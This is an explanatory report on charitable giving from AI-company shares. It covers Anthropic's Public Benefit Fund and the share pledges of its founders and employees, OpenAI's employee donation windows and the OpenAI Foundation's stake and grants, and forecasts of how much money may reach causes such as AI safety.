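Anthropic announced its Public Benefit Fund on 18 October 2026, eight days before it published its prospectus. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) commits 5% of the company's shares and says the board may add another 2% for every 50% rise in the company's value above a set baseline. Canelakes gives the initial stake as 846.8 million shares, which was 5% of the fully diluted total on 30 June. Because Anthropic issued more shares in the IPO, that stake is now about 4.7%.

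TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 offer price, which would put the first increase at about $124.50 a share. The stock closed less than 3% below that level on 3 December, two weeks after the listing. An extra 2% of the company would be worth about $45 billion at that price, though the board could decline to add it.

The wording leaves unclear whether Anthropic would measure each later increase from the original baseline or from the previous step. If it uses the original baseline, the steps come at 1.5, 2, 2.5 and 3 times the starting value, and Anthropic could have put 13% of its shares into the fund at a valuation of $4.5 trillion. If each 50% rise builds on the last, the steps come at 1.5 and 2.25 times the starting value, and the fund would have 9%. The difference is worth $180 billion at that valuation. Anthropic has promised more detail on the thresholds.

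The fund may make large donations to nonprofits or pay money directly to "specific populations". Anthropic's one example of such a population is workers whose jobs AI disrupts. Before the fund existed, the company had committed $200 million to studying and addressing AI's effects on work, which equals about 0.3% of the fund's value at the offer price. It said "bolder approaches may be needed".

Anthropic has also made gifts outside the fund. In November it promised $50 million to Bay Area nonprofits, to be given through a donor-advised fund at the San Francisco Foundation. The first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a firefighters' toy programme and GLIDE, a San Francisco charity. In June it pledged $150 million to Claude Corps, which places early-career workers at nonprofits to help them use AI. These gifts come from the company and do not count towards the founders' personal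 pledge.

### Who controls the fund and what the public can see

The fund is a limited liability company (LLC) that Anthropic wholly owns. Anthropic said it chose this form over a tax-exempt charity so that it could move between different kinds of giving. Mark Zuckerberg's philanthropy also uses an LLC, while Gates and Michael Dell set up private foundations, according to *Ahead of massive IPOs, AI companies are sketching plans*, an Associated Press story published by Boston 25 News.

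| | Private foundation | Company-owned LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Public list of grants and recipients | Required every year | Not required |
| Minimum spending | About 5% of assets a year | None |
| Pay of directors and top staff | Public | Usually private |
| Deals with founders and other insiders | Mostly forbidden | No special ban |
| Payments to individuals | Only for charitable purposes | Allowed |
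| Political campaigns | Forbidden | Allowed, though Anthropic has ruled them out |

The spending rule alone would make a large difference. A foundation with $70 billion would have to spend about $3.5 billion a year, while Anthropic's fund could hold its shares for a decade and spend nothing.

The LLC has one practical advantage over a charity if Anthropic wants to help displaced workers. A charity can give cash to people in need, but would struggle to justify paying everyone in an occupation regardless of income. Brian Mittendorf, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, told the Associated Press that payments outside traditional charity put a company in a "gray area", because it is less clear how the public benefits.

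Who owns the shares matters more than the legal form. When an employee donates shares and Anthropic matches them, the shares go permanently to an independent charity, but shares in the fund still belong to an Anthropic subsidiary. Under American accounting rules, shares held by a company's subsidiary do not count as outstanding, and Delaware law bars the subsidiary from voting them. Existing shareholders therefore bear little cost until the fund gives the shares away or sells them and spends the proceeds. Anthropic gets no tax deduction until a public charity receives something. Mittendorf said the announcement "reflects more of an intention to do things in the future".

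As sole owner, Anthropic could ordinarily change the fund's purpose or take the shares back, unless the LLC's governing agreement prevents it. That agreement is the most useful document the company could publish. A clause that barred Anthropic from reclaiming the shares, or gave outsiders a veto, would make the fund less like a corporate plan and much more like a gift.

For now, Anthropic's board is responsible for the fund. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, a global health leader and former managing director of GiveWell, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026). In its prospectus, Anthropic describes the trustees as financially disinterested. They may therefore be better placed than the founders to ask whether the fund is doing any good, but their power is over board seats, not the company's daily management.

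Anthropic's stock-market listing provides some of the openness the LLC lacks. Its audited accounts should show any large charitable expense, and Delaware law requires a public benefit corporation to report to stockholders on its public benefit at least every two years. Sultan and Shah reported for Reuters that Anthropic also plans to publish a public-benefit report and explain the fund's governance in the coming months, but it could make all these disclosures without naming any recipients.

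The announcement made the 5% commitment subject to stockholder approval. According to Canelakes' account of the prospectus, Anthropic had contributed the shares, which suggests that stockholders had approved the plan by then. A private Delaware company can get such approval within days by collecting written consents from holders of enough votes. But companies also use a prospectus to describe steps they will complete just before listing, so the approval may have come later. If stockholders approved the plan before the IPO, the new public investors had no part in the decision. Jay Ritter, who studies IPOs at the University of Florida, told the Associated Press that announcing the fund beforehand at least let them "know what they're buying".

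### Adding up to "roughly 20%"

Anthropic says that the fund, the founders' pledge and the employee programme will together direct roughly 20% of its shares to the public good. The share counts nearly support this figure. The percentages below use the fully diluted total of 30 June, about 16.9 billion shares.

| Promise | Shares | Part of the company | Who can still stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | 5.0% | Anthropic |
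| Founders' pledge | 1.35 billion | 8.0% | Each founder |
| Employees' pledges and the match | 792 million | 4.7% | Each employee |
| Total | 2.99 billion | 17.7% | |

The total is about 400 million shares short of 20%. Past donations by employees, with the company's match, might account for up to one percentage point, and rounding could explain the rest. The percentage also depends on which shares are counted. The same promises come to about 24% of the shares outstanding before the IPO, but between 16% and 17% of the larger, fully diluted total after it. The $200 million for research on AI and work, which Boston 25 News mentions just before the 20%, is too small to affect any of these figures.

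"Roughly 20%" therefore fairly describes what people have promised. At the offer price, that is about $248 billion, and almost half of it depends on seven people who can withdraw. When the company announced the figure, Anthropic, its founders and its staff had not irrevocably given any of this away, except for gifts that employees had already made.

### Criticism from left and right

Sceptics of corporate power mainly complain that Anthropic is asking for credit while keeping control. Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University and a frequent critic of AI companies, accused it of "trying to curry public favor while still holding control and resisting disclosure". He has a point about the fund's structure, since Anthropic chose a form that requires little disclosure and has not yet explained who will run it. The complaint would be much weaker if the company published a binding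 agreement and a yearly list of grants.

The Los Angeles Times column *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026) criticized the company's governance more broadly. The columnist counted 42 uses of the phrase "Company Purpose" in the prospectus and argued that shareholders must trust the founders to do right by humanity, because public investors will have "zero voice". That phrase is only a slight overstatement. Ordinary shareholders have 49.9% of the votes on general matters, but the founders decide among themselves how to cast the other 50.1% as a block, so other shareholders could not outvote them even if the founders disagreed with one another. Other shareholders also could not force the fund to spend its money or explain its choices.

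Phil Buchanan, president of the Center for Effective Philanthropy, was more welcoming, and was glad of the commitment at a time when some billionaires belittle philanthropy. He also warned Anthropic against the "arrogance" of earlier technology donors who assumed that success in business had taught them how to give, and recommended supporting existing effective nonprofits.

Critics on the right have focused on the founders' beliefs. Olson reports that the Trump White House has attacked effective altruism, stressing its interest in animal welfare and its comparisons of the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, publicised a line from the 2010 post in which Amodei judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse than an infant's death". Budowich listed it among the "insane beliefs" behind Anthropic's approach to charity.

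Anyone who divides a health budget faces the same choice, though the sentence sounds cold out of context. Malaria nets mostly save young children, while HIV treatment mostly saves adults, so a donor who funds one over the other has made a comparison even without writing down a number. Budowich would have a better argument about scale. Amodei's weighting would matter far more if it guided $70 billion of company stock than it did when he was giving away a student's savings, but nothing Anthropic has published about the fund shows that it will.

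The charge of partisanship is harder to settle. Anthropic has promised that none of the equity in the fund will pay for lobbying or political giving, in the United States or abroad. The promise does not cover the founders, the employees or the rest of the company's money, and in 2026 Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic had $16.3 billion of revenue in the first half of that year, so it hardly needs the fund to afford a donation of that size, though a critic could say that the fund frees cash for politics by paying for charity that the company would otherwise have financed itself.

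Anthropic can also point out that Public First Action is bipartisan and that Chris Liddell, who worked in Trump's first White House, sits on Anthropic's board. Neither fact will satisfy people who regard AI regulation as a left-wing cause. The company has said little in reply to its critics. It declined to comment to the Los Angeles Times, citing rules that restrict what companies may say around an IPO.

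Musk, whose company competes with Anthropic, proposed giving the shares directly to the public, and promised every child in America one of his SpaceX shares. Giving Anthropic's shares to the public would remove the founders' discretion, which critics on both sides dislike. But at the offer price, the fund would provide only about $200 for each person in the United States, compared with $70,000 each if it went only to a million workers who had lost their jobs.

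## OpenAI's donation windows for employees and the foundation that owns its shares

The largest block of OpenAI stock held for charity belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. At the end of 2025 the foundation's stake was worth about $167 billion, more than twice the value of Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund at the offer price. OpenAI's employees can donate their shares only when the company opens a window, which it is known to have done in 2021, 2022 and November 2025.

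### Why staff waited three years

Until its restructuring in October 2025, OpenAI gave employees profit participation units, claims on future profits rather than ordinary shares. Holders needed the company's approval to transfer them, according to *OpenAI employees say company has thwarted efforts to donate equity*, an unsigned summary of press reporting from 2025. OpenAI made at least one exception in 2023 but held no general donation round that year.

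Early in 2024, OpenAI let staff sell some equity in a tender offer and told them to expect a chance to donate soon afterwards. It then postponed the donation round indefinitely. Field's original report for The Verge in November 2025, *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*, cited a source who put the delay at about 18 months. Employees complained in Slack threads and at company meetings. They had particular reason to feel misled because OpenAI had used the chance to donate equity to attract recruits. Some already distrusted the company's control over their shares because they had learned that it might take back vested equity from people who broke non-disparagement agreements.

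Sarah Friar, the chief financial officer, had told staff that closing funding rounds and converting the company to a for-profit structure came first. That is a fair reason for some delay, because employees' units were hard to value while OpenAI was negotiating how much of its future profits the nonprofit would own, and a donor needs a defensible value to claim a deduction.

But OpenAI kept arranging share sales during the same period, so uncertainty about value cannot be the whole explanation. The company can choose the buyers in a tender offer, but employees who donate equity choose who receives it. The unsigned summary mentions a possible concern that AI safety nonprofits would become OpenAI shareholders. If that was the obstacle, OpenAI could have required employees to give through donor-advised funds, whose sponsors would then own the shares.

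### The November 2025 round

OpenAI finally invited current and former employees with eligible shares to join a donation round in November 2025. It gave them less time to decide than the 20 business days that American rules require for a tender offer, though it strongly recommended that they consult a tax or financial adviser. Rushing the decision about how much to give is worse than rushing the choice of charities, because a donor can't reverse the gift but can use a donor-advised fund (DAF) to choose the charities later.

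The timing also hurt employees who had sold equity in an October tender offer at about $430 a unit. By the donation round, the fair market value was about $483, which Field's source attributed partly to the restructuring, because it had reduced the nonprofit's claim on future profits. Some employees had fewer units left to give because they had not known that a round was coming.

A Californian in the top tax bracket who sold 1,000 units in October to donate the proceeds would have had about $270,000 after tax, assuming the units had cost her almost nothing and the whole gain qualified for long-term capital gains rates. If she had waited a month and given the units directly, charity would have received $483,000, nearly 80% more.

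The delay may not have reduced the eventual gifts to charities as a whole. OpenAI's valuation rose from about $86 billion in early 2024 to $500 billion in October 2025, so employees who kept their equity could give far more after the wait than before it. But charities went without the money in the meantime, and nobody could have known that the valuation would rise.

The donation round at least fell within the 2025 tax year, so employees who had sold shares in October could deduct their donations from an unusually high income and avoid the tighter federal limits on deductions that began in 2026.

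There seems to be no public figure for how much staff gave, nor any report of a later round. A later round could have gone unreported, though, because OpenAI announced the 2025 round in an email to staff and outsiders learned of it from a leaked memo. OpenAI also doesn't appear to match employees' gifts with shares of its own, so charities would receive $1 million from a $1 million gift of OpenAI stock. They would receive $4 million from the same gift by an early Anthropic employee, if it fell within that company's matching cap.

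### Waiting for a listing

OpenAI has filed for an IPO but has not completed one. It announced a confidential filing in June 2026 and said a listing "may be a while" (Eadicicco and Duffy, 2026, *OpenAI files for IPO*). In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, ruled out a listing in 2026. On 4 November its president, Greg Brockman, said the company expected to be ready in 2027 (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027*). Two weeks later, Altman told a conference that OpenAI would list sooner or later, but that a private company can more easily handle some decisions about safety (askanews, *OpenAI, Altman*).

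On the prediction market Kalshi, the odds that OpenAI would officially announce an IPO by June 2027 fell from over 50% to about 28% during November, and the odds for October 2027 stood at 50%, according to Teleborsa's *OpenAI, IPO potrebbe slittare a fine 2027* (2026). In early December, *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026), a Wall Street Journal story republished in Hindustan Times, reported that sales had stalled since the third quarter and that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation in its latest funding round, which valued it at $1.25 trillion.

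If OpenAI listed in October 2027 with a customary six-month lock-up, most staff could not freely donate their shares until spring 2028, about a year later than many Anthropic employees. Until then, they could donate shares only if OpenAI opened another donation window.

In December 2025 OpenAI told staff that it would no longer make new employees wait six months before any equity vested, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI to End Equity Vesting Period for Employees, WSJ Says* (2025). New employees now own some of their equity sooner, but they still can't donate it without the company's permission.

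### The foundation's stake and its grants

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory and set up a for-profit subsidiary in 2019. The nonprofit's spending fell from $51 million in 2018 to $3.3 million in 2019, according to WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026). In 2024 it gave away $7.6 million.

OpenAI's October 2025 restructuring gave its nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, about 26% of the company. According to a tax filing obtained by the New York Times, the foundation started 2025 with about $14 million and ended it with $140.2 billion in equity, plus rights to further shares worth $26.8 billion (Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026)). That made it the largest charity in the United States by estimated assets, ahead of Harvard University and the Gates Foundation.

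The foundation's stake is probably worth much more now, although new investors have since bought shares, which reduces its percentage. If it still holds between 20% and 25% of the company, its equity would be worth $250 billion to $312 billion at the latest valuation. The further rights are harder to value, because OpenAI said in 2025 that they would pay off only if its share price rose more than tenfold, and only after 15 years.

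The foundation has promised far less than it owns, and most of what it has promised has no deadline.

| Date | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Health and "AI resilience", no time frame | $25 billion |
| 2025 | 208 community nonprofits | $40.5 million |
| March 2026 | All programmes, over the next year | At least $1 billion |
| May 2026 | AI's effects on jobs and the economy | $250 million |
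| September 2026 | Scientific datasets for health research | More than $125 million |
| October 2026 | 163 community nonprofits | $50 million |

The foundation uses the term "AI resilience" for work on reducing the harms of AI. This includes making models safer, protecting young users and preparing for biological threats, whether natural or made with AI's help, according to Observer's *Bret Taylor Leads OpenAI Foundation’s $1B Drive for A.I. Safety and Health* (2026). The $250 million for jobs is meant to track economic effects, support workers through near-term disruption and test ways of spreading AI's benefits, according to Next Wave Wire's *OpenAI’s $250 Million Jobs Push Arrives* (2026).

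The health grants pay for things that a company or university has little reason to fund alone. Mahajan and Trefethen (2026), in *Public Data for Health*, give the example of OpenADMET, a project that will publish data on how the body absorbs and distributes small molecules, so that researchers can test whether AI predicts this well enough to make drug development less risky. The community grants, by contrast, average about $300,000 each in the 2026 round, and the recipients include arts organisations and local news outlets. Recipients may spend the money as they like and need not use OpenAI's products or any other AI tool (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026).

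By early December 2026 the foundation had approved $1 billion in grants within eight months and paid out several hundred million dollars, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI基金会成美国资产规模最大慈善机构* (2026), a Chinese relay of the New York Times story. It approved the sum it had promised in March ahead of schedule, but $1 billion is only about 0.6% of its end-2025 assets. A private foundation of the same size would ordinarily have to spend more than $8 billion a year, but the OpenAI Foundation is not classed as one. At $1 billion a year, it would take until about 2050 to meet its $25 billion commitment.

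Caution explains part of the gap. The foundation had almost no grantmaking staff a year ago, its shares are still hard to sell, and charities can't use $8 billion well at short notice. These reasons will weaken as the foundation hires people and the company approaches a stock market listing.

### Who decides

The foundation's board can appoint and remove the company's directors under an agreement OpenAI made with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In practice, the two boards are hard to separate because Bret Taylor chairs both, and nearly all of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring was completed.

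Some of the foundation's senior staff also come from OpenAI. Wojciech Zaremba, an OpenAI co-founder, runs the resilience programme, and Anna Makanju, formerly the company's vice president of global impact, runs the work with civil society. Jacob Trefethen, who leads the health programme, came from Coefficient Giving. In September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, a well-known AI safety researcher who once worked at OpenAI, had joined its board.

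This overlap is most awkward for grants on AI safety. The same directors oversee a company that releases powerful models and grants to people who study the dangers of such models. They could fund severe critics of OpenAI, and a large grant to one would be good evidence of their independence. But they have a stake in the company's reputation, and the grants would be paid for with shares whose value the criticism might reduce.

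Employees who put shares into donor-advised funds don't have to follow a common policy, so one can support a campaign against OpenAI while another funds malaria nets. They may also choose causes that a well-known foundation would avoid. The Information reported that because many AI researchers have ties to effective altruism, money could go to neglected causes such as the welfare of shrimp and wild animals. The foundation's causes so far, which include Alzheimer's research and community arts, are more conventional.

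Employees, however, share an industry and often a social circle, so 1,000 separate decisions may still favour the same few charities. The foundation can also take on projects that scattered donors would struggle to coordinate, such as $125 million of scientific datasets.

The OpenAI Foundation is also more open about where its money goes than employees who give through donor-advised funds (DAFs). It must list its larger grants to American organisations in its annual tax filing, although the filing for 2025 reached the press only in December 2026. DAF sponsors list their grants too, but they need not say which donor recommended each one, so outsiders usually can't see what an OpenAI engineer funded.

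The foundation's assets are more secure than a personal pledge because they already belong to a charity, and state attorneys general can go to court if its directors misuse them. An employee can change her mind until she donates. But an employee who has pledged half her shares may donate that half within a few years, while the foundation could keep most of its stake for decades without breaking any promise.

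Brian Mittendorf, the Ohio State accounting professor, told WTOP News that whether OpenAI's products serve humanity is as important as the foundation's money, which is what people focus on. Unlike employee donors, the foundation's board can influence those products directly. If it used that power well, the effect could be larger than that of its grants, though much harder for outsiders to measure.

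### Staff at other AI companies

Google DeepMind and Meta pay their staff partly in the listed shares of large parent companies. Once those shares vest, employees can generally sell or donate them outside blackout periods, so they don't need a donation window. But the shares are less likely to have multiplied in value since the employees received them, which reduces the tax advantage of donating them. Google bought DeepMind from its early shareholders in 2014 for a reported £400 million, a tiny fraction of what OpenAI or Anthropic is worth today.

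Staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, are in a position closer to that of Anthropic's staff. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and has since listed on the stock market, so xAI employees can sell or give away their shares once these have vested and any lock-up has ended. Musk's own giving gets more attention. His foundation gave away nearly $400 million in 2025, more than three-quarters of it to another nonprofit he founded, which runs a school in Texas (*Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026)).

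None of these three employers is known for an equity match or a collective pledge like Anthropic's. Google has long matched employees' donations, but only up to about $10,000 per employee a year, which is small compared with a gift of early stock. Individual employees may still give large sums that nobody reports.

Staff can give on Anthropic's scale only if many of them received shares early, when the company was worth little, as the first employees of both OpenAI and Anthropic did. A prior commitment to giving also matters, and Anthropic probably has the advantage there, because effective altruism seems to have more followers among its staff. A match multiplies what committed people give and may persuade some others to give. Donors also need a convenient procedure and enough notice to plan. OpenAI could easily provide both by opening a donation round alongside every tender offer.

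## Forecasts of how much will be given, and whether other donors should give sooner

Published forecasts of giving from AI-company shares range from $250 million in total to $100 billion a year, and much of the disagreement is about what to count. Some forecasters add up the shares that people have promised to give, while others estimate what charities will receive in a year. The yearly figure can remain a small part of the promised total for a long time.

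| Forecast | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forum guess, while Anthropic was private | Everything its staff will donate | $250 million to $1 billion |
| Donation adviser's post, March 2026 | A tenth of Anthropic at $1 trillion | $100 billion |
| Ransohoff, May 2026 | Yearly giving by the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's founders and staff | At least $37 billion a year |
| TechCrunch, November 2026 | Anthropic's fund, employees' pledges and the match | $156 billion |

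### Adding up promised shares

TechCrunch's $156 billion is the value of about 1.64 billion shares at roughly $95 each. About $80 billion of it comes from the Public Benefit Fund, and the rest comes from employees' pledges and the match. The total does not include the founders' pledge.

Canelakes repriced TechCrunch's total at $144 billion on 23 November and $136 billion at the offer price. The same shares were worth $121 billion at the low of 25 November and $198 billion on 3 December. Any forecast that multiplies shares by a price will go out of date about as quickly.

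Canelakes also notes that $144 billion equals nearly a quarter of the $617 billion that Americans gave to charity in 2025. The comparison shows how large the promise is, but it compares a stock of assets with a single year's giving. If the holders gave away a tenth of the shares each year, they would add about 2% to annual American giving.

The donation adviser who posted in March 2026 made a rougher estimate of $100 billion, which was 10% of a $1 trillion valuation. If that was about right, the adviser concluded, Anthropic stock made up most of the wealth of donors who care chiefly about the long-term future. The adviser described the numbers as quick guesses that somebody should check. The adviser's forecast of the listing has held up fairly well. It was that Anthropic would probably list late in 2026, at about $900 billion, and that large-scale giving would begin three to nine months later.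 The company listed in November at a much higher value, and the lock-up makes large gifts possible between February and August 2027, as the adviser expected.

### How $370 billion became $37 billion a year

Nan Ransohoff, head of public goods at the payments company Stripe, published the most widely repeated forecast in her essay "The Third Wave of American Philanthropy". According to TNW, a technology news site, she put the combined charitable assets of the OpenAI Foundation, Anthropic's founders and Anthropic's employees at about $370 billion. She assumed that 10% of this would be given away each year.

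Many people have repeated Ransohoff's estimate of $37 billion, which can make it look like several independent estimates. The Associated Press story on KSL cites her figure. Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* rounds it up in an interview with Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving. TNW points out that Berger's number essentially comes from Ransohoff's model, and that the organisation restating it is likely to benefit most. Coefficient Giving advises other donors as well as its founders, so it has an interest in a large wave of giving, though that does not make the number wrong.

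The 10% figure is the weakest part of the model. The table applies it to the same three groups using more recent values. It values the OpenAI Foundation's equity at the low end of the earlier estimate and Anthropic at the offer price.

| Holder | Value | Yearly giving at 10% | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | $250bn | $25bn | Approved $1bn in eight months |
| Anthropic's founders | $112bn | $11bn | Can transfer no pledged shares before about May 2027 |
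| Anthropic's employees, with the match | $66bn | $7bn | Can transfer most shares from spring 2027 |
| Total | $428bn | $43bn | |

More than half of the total comes from the OpenAI Foundation. To meet Ransohoff's assumption, the foundation would have to give away $25 billion every year, as much as its whole open-ended commitment to health and AI resilience. If it continued at its recent pace of about $1.5 billion a year and everyone else paid out 10%, the total would be $19 billion.

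*Reflections on “third wave” philanthropy and a new generation of tech wealth* gives a range of $37 billion to $100 billion a year and calls it all speculative. To reach the upper figure, the holders would have to pay out 27% of Ransohoff's $370 billion each year. The essay wrongly treats the OpenAI Foundation as a private foundation that must pay out 5% a year.

A contributor to Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* objects that wealthy people have tended to give away only 1% or 1.5% a year, despite very public efforts to persuade them to give more. At 1.5%, $370 billion would mean $5.6 billion in donations a year. The contributor thinks Ransohoff's figure could as easily be a radical underestimate as a radical overestimate.

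That historical rate is a better guide to the founders' giving than to the employees'. It is based on rich people giving away money they could have kept, and the founders could still keep their pledged shares. Employees can't take back shares they have put into a donor-advised fund (DAF), so grants of 10% a year from those accounts are quite plausible.

In *Surfing the Third Wave of Philanthropy* (2026), an adviser at the consultancy Geneva Global recalls similar excitement about the Giving Pledge, donor-advised funds and the novelist MacKenzie Scott, and predicts that AI money will also transform less than people think. Scott doesn't fit this argument well, because she has given away more than $26 billion in only a few years. One determined donor can give much faster than the historical average, and the AI companies have created several people with comparable fortunes.

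### The low guesses and the filing

Before the listing, people close to effective altruism (EA) forecast much smaller amounts. Early in 2025, when Anthropic was reportedly raising money at a $60 billion valuation, a forum user called akrolsmir estimated that employees would give $90 million a year. The user derived a $9 billion pool of equity from the company's value, then assumed that a fifth of the employees would give a fifth of their equity over four years. Anthropic's match would bring the total to $180 million a year at one for one, or $360 million at three for one.

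One participant called the assumptions "very optimistic". Another offered to bet at even odds that staff would donate more than $400 million within four years, not counting any matching donations.

In a later discussion, a sceptic guessed that Anthropic's staff would donate between $250 million and $1 billion in total, because almost nobody gives away half of what they have. The sceptic recalled that even people who describe themselves as earning money to donate it typically give about 5% of their income, and added that senior staff, who hold most of the stock, might be more selfish than average. Others replied that Anthropic's early hires included many effective altruists, and that a three-for-one match was an unusually strong reason to pledge.

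If a gift to a DAF counts as a donation, Anthropic's filing has already made these guesses out of date. Employees' own gifts in August 2026 were worth at least $670 million, enough to win the even bet in under two years. With the match included, the gifts far exceeded the sceptic's upper figure.

The share price explains much of the error. Employees gave roughly 12 million shares in August, which would have been worth only about $170 million at the price investors paid in September 2025. The sceptic may have been right about how few people give half of their wealth, since pledges cover less than 8% of what staff appear to hold. But those holdings are so large that even a small part of them is a lot of money, and the company's match more than triples the amount given.

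The guesses have been more accurate if donations are counted only when a grant reaches a working charity. The filing covers shares that employees and the company have handed over, and neither Anthropic nor the DAF sponsors appear to have published how much of their value has since been granted to charities. That amount could still be well under $1 billion.

### How fast donor-advised funds pay out

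American DAFs pay out faster than many critics suppose. The National Philanthropic Trust, a sponsor that also compiles national figures, reported a payout rate of about 24% for 2023, far above the 5% minimum for private foundations. The trust calculates this rate by dividing the year's grants by the accounts' assets at the end of the previous year.

The national payout rate is a poor guide to any one account. The DAF Research Collaborative studied just over 50,000 accounts and found that the median account paid out about 9% in 2022, half the average of 18%. Many donors empty their accounts within months, while others leave the money invested for years.

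Fast accounts can also distort the payout rate. Suppose one account starts the year with $10 million and makes no grants. Another starts with $1 million, receives $5 million more and grants $5 million. Together they started with $11 million and granted $5 million, a payout rate of 45%, although the larger account gave nothing. The national figure can also include transfers from one DAF to another, which bring no money to a working charity.

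Anthropic's donors differ from the typical account holder in ways that could raise or lower the payout rate. Many expect AI to change the world within a few years and may want to spend before it does. They are also busy and new to giving on this scale, so they could need a long time to find good uses for $20 million each. A rate of 24% is therefore possible but shouldn't be the default assumption, and 5% would be disappointing but not surprising.

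### A model for AI safety

A simple multiplication turns promised shares into grants:

Yearly grants to a cause = shares promised × share price × part of the promises kept × yearly payout rate × part going to that cause

The table applies this to the 792 million shares that employees' pledges and the match cover. It leaves out the founders, the Public Benefit Fund and everything from OpenAI. The number of shares is an estimate, and every other input is an assumption.

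| | Low | Middle | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share price when employees give | $40 | $83 | $120 |
| Promises kept | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| Money in DAFs | $16bn | $49bn | $86bn |
| Yearly payout | 5% | 12% | 25% |
| Yearly grants to all causes | $0.8bn | $5.9bn | $21bn |
| Part going to AI safety | 10% | 25% | 40% |
| Yearly grants to AI safety | $79 million | $1.5bn | $8.6bn |

The high result is more than 100 times the low one. The share price gets most of the attention but accounts for only a factor of three, while payout accounts for a factor of five and the choice of cause for a factor of four. Donors will decide on payout and cause after they have given the shares away, so even a complete record of gifts to DAFs in 2027 would leave most of the uncertainty unresolved.

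The extreme cases are unlikely because all the inputs would have to go the same way, but they are more likely than they would be if the inputs varied independently. If AI progress speeds up, the share price may rise just as donors become more worried and decide to spend faster on safety. If the stock collapses, employees could feel poorer and keep more of what they promised to give.

No one keeps a complete count of philanthropic funding for AI safety. A commonly cited estimate for 2024 is $110 million to $130 million, about half of it from Coefficient Giving. The field has probably grown since then, so the comparison with an assumed $300 million is also useful.

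| Case | New grants as a multiple of $120 million | As a multiple of $300 million |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Middle | 12 | 5 |
| High | 71 | 29 |

Even the low case would add noticeably to the funding of a field this small. In the middle case, Anthropic's employees would become by far the largest source of AI safety funding. The high case is hard to take literally because it would require the field to spend $8.6 billion in a year, and donors would probably slow down or turn to other causes long before that.

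Yearly grants in the high case would also fall, from $8.6 billion to $2.7 billion by the fifth year, if donors pay out 25% of the remaining money each year and add nothing, ignoring investment returns. At a 5% payout, ordinary returns could keep grants steady or growing for decades.

The founders' giving could add to any of these results. If they put half of their pledged shares, valued at the offer price, into foundations that paid out 5% a year, and a sixth of those grants went to AI safety, the field would receive about $470 million more each year. That increase would be larger than either estimate of the field's current budget.

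### Kaufman's case for giving early

If a cause will soon have several times as much money, its existing donors may do more good by giving before the new money arrives. Jeff Kaufman, who works on early detection of pandemics and usually donates half his income, made this argument in *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (December 2025). He was considering using some of his savings to give more that year.

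His example is a charity that will receive $1 million from other donors this year and $10 million next year. A donor with $200,000 could give it all now, which would bring the charity's budget to $1.2 million this year and leave it at $10 million next year. She could also split the money evenly between the two years, for budgets of $1.1 million and $10.1 million. The second $100,000 would raise this year's budget by 9% but next year's by only 1%.

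Comparing percentages in this way amounts to assuming that a charity's value grows with the logarithm of its budget, so that every doubling adds the same amount of good. Going from $1 million to $2 million would help as much as going from $10 million to $20 million, and the good done by an extra dollar would be inversely proportional to the budget. In Kaufman's example, a donor would have to give about $909,000 next year to do as much good as the second $100,000 does now.

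By the same rule, a dollar given before a whole field's budget quadruples does about four times as much good as a dollar given afterwards. AI safety's budget would quadruple from $300 million a year with $900 million of new money annually, which is well below the middle case in the model.

The logarithm is a convenient assumption, and no one has measured whether it holds for AI safety. If returns diminish more slowly, so that value grows as the square root of the budget, a dollar given before the budget quadruples is worth two given afterwards. If they diminish faster, so that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the square of the budget, the earlier dollar is worth sixteen later ones.

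A donor who waits can also invest her money. If it doubles while the field's budget quadruples, giving now is only twice as good as giving later. Giving early is better as long as the field's budget grows faster than her investments. Even by this reasoning, an Anthropic employee whose shares rose fifteenfold between March 2025 and the listing would generally have done better to wait. Kaufman's argument is mainly for donors with ordinary savings.

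He had a personal reason to take the argument seriously, since he regrets not giving more money to 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity close to effective altruism, before Coefficient Giving began funding it. He has also found in his own work that expanding a programme takes time, so he thought the best early gifts would help organisations prepare to use later money well.

### Whether large funders have already adjusted

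One reader replied that large funders should already have adjusted for the expected increase in donations. If Coefficient Giving and GiveWell expect more money next year, they can spend more of their own this year, until a dollar does about as much good in either year. A small donor would then do very little extra good by giving early. The reader accepted that the large funders might misjudge the increase, but would be surprised if they were completely wrong.

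Some funders are already spending more because they expect more money to come. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its commitment to GiveWell to $1 billion, saying it expected "considerably more future funding for this kind of work". Berger said his organisation might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends", according to KSL.

A large funder can do this only with money it already has, not with shares Anthropic employees have yet to give, and only for work it is willing to support. In theory, a donor with cash could fund an employee's favourite charity now, and the employee could fund the donor's favourite after the lock-up. The March 2026 post warned that such trades easily go wrong. The two donors may disagree about how good each charity is, and nobody could enforce the employee's promise.

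Small donors therefore have the best case for giving early to groups that big funders avoid, but only if Anthropic's staff are likely to support those groups later. David Manheim, replying to Kaufman, pointed out that the staff's donations will help some causes more than others. He thought they were unlikely to help the campaign group PauseAI. If its budget is not going to grow, a dollar will do about as much good there next year as now. He expected much more money for research on the inner workings of AI models, and suggested training people for it before the money arrives.

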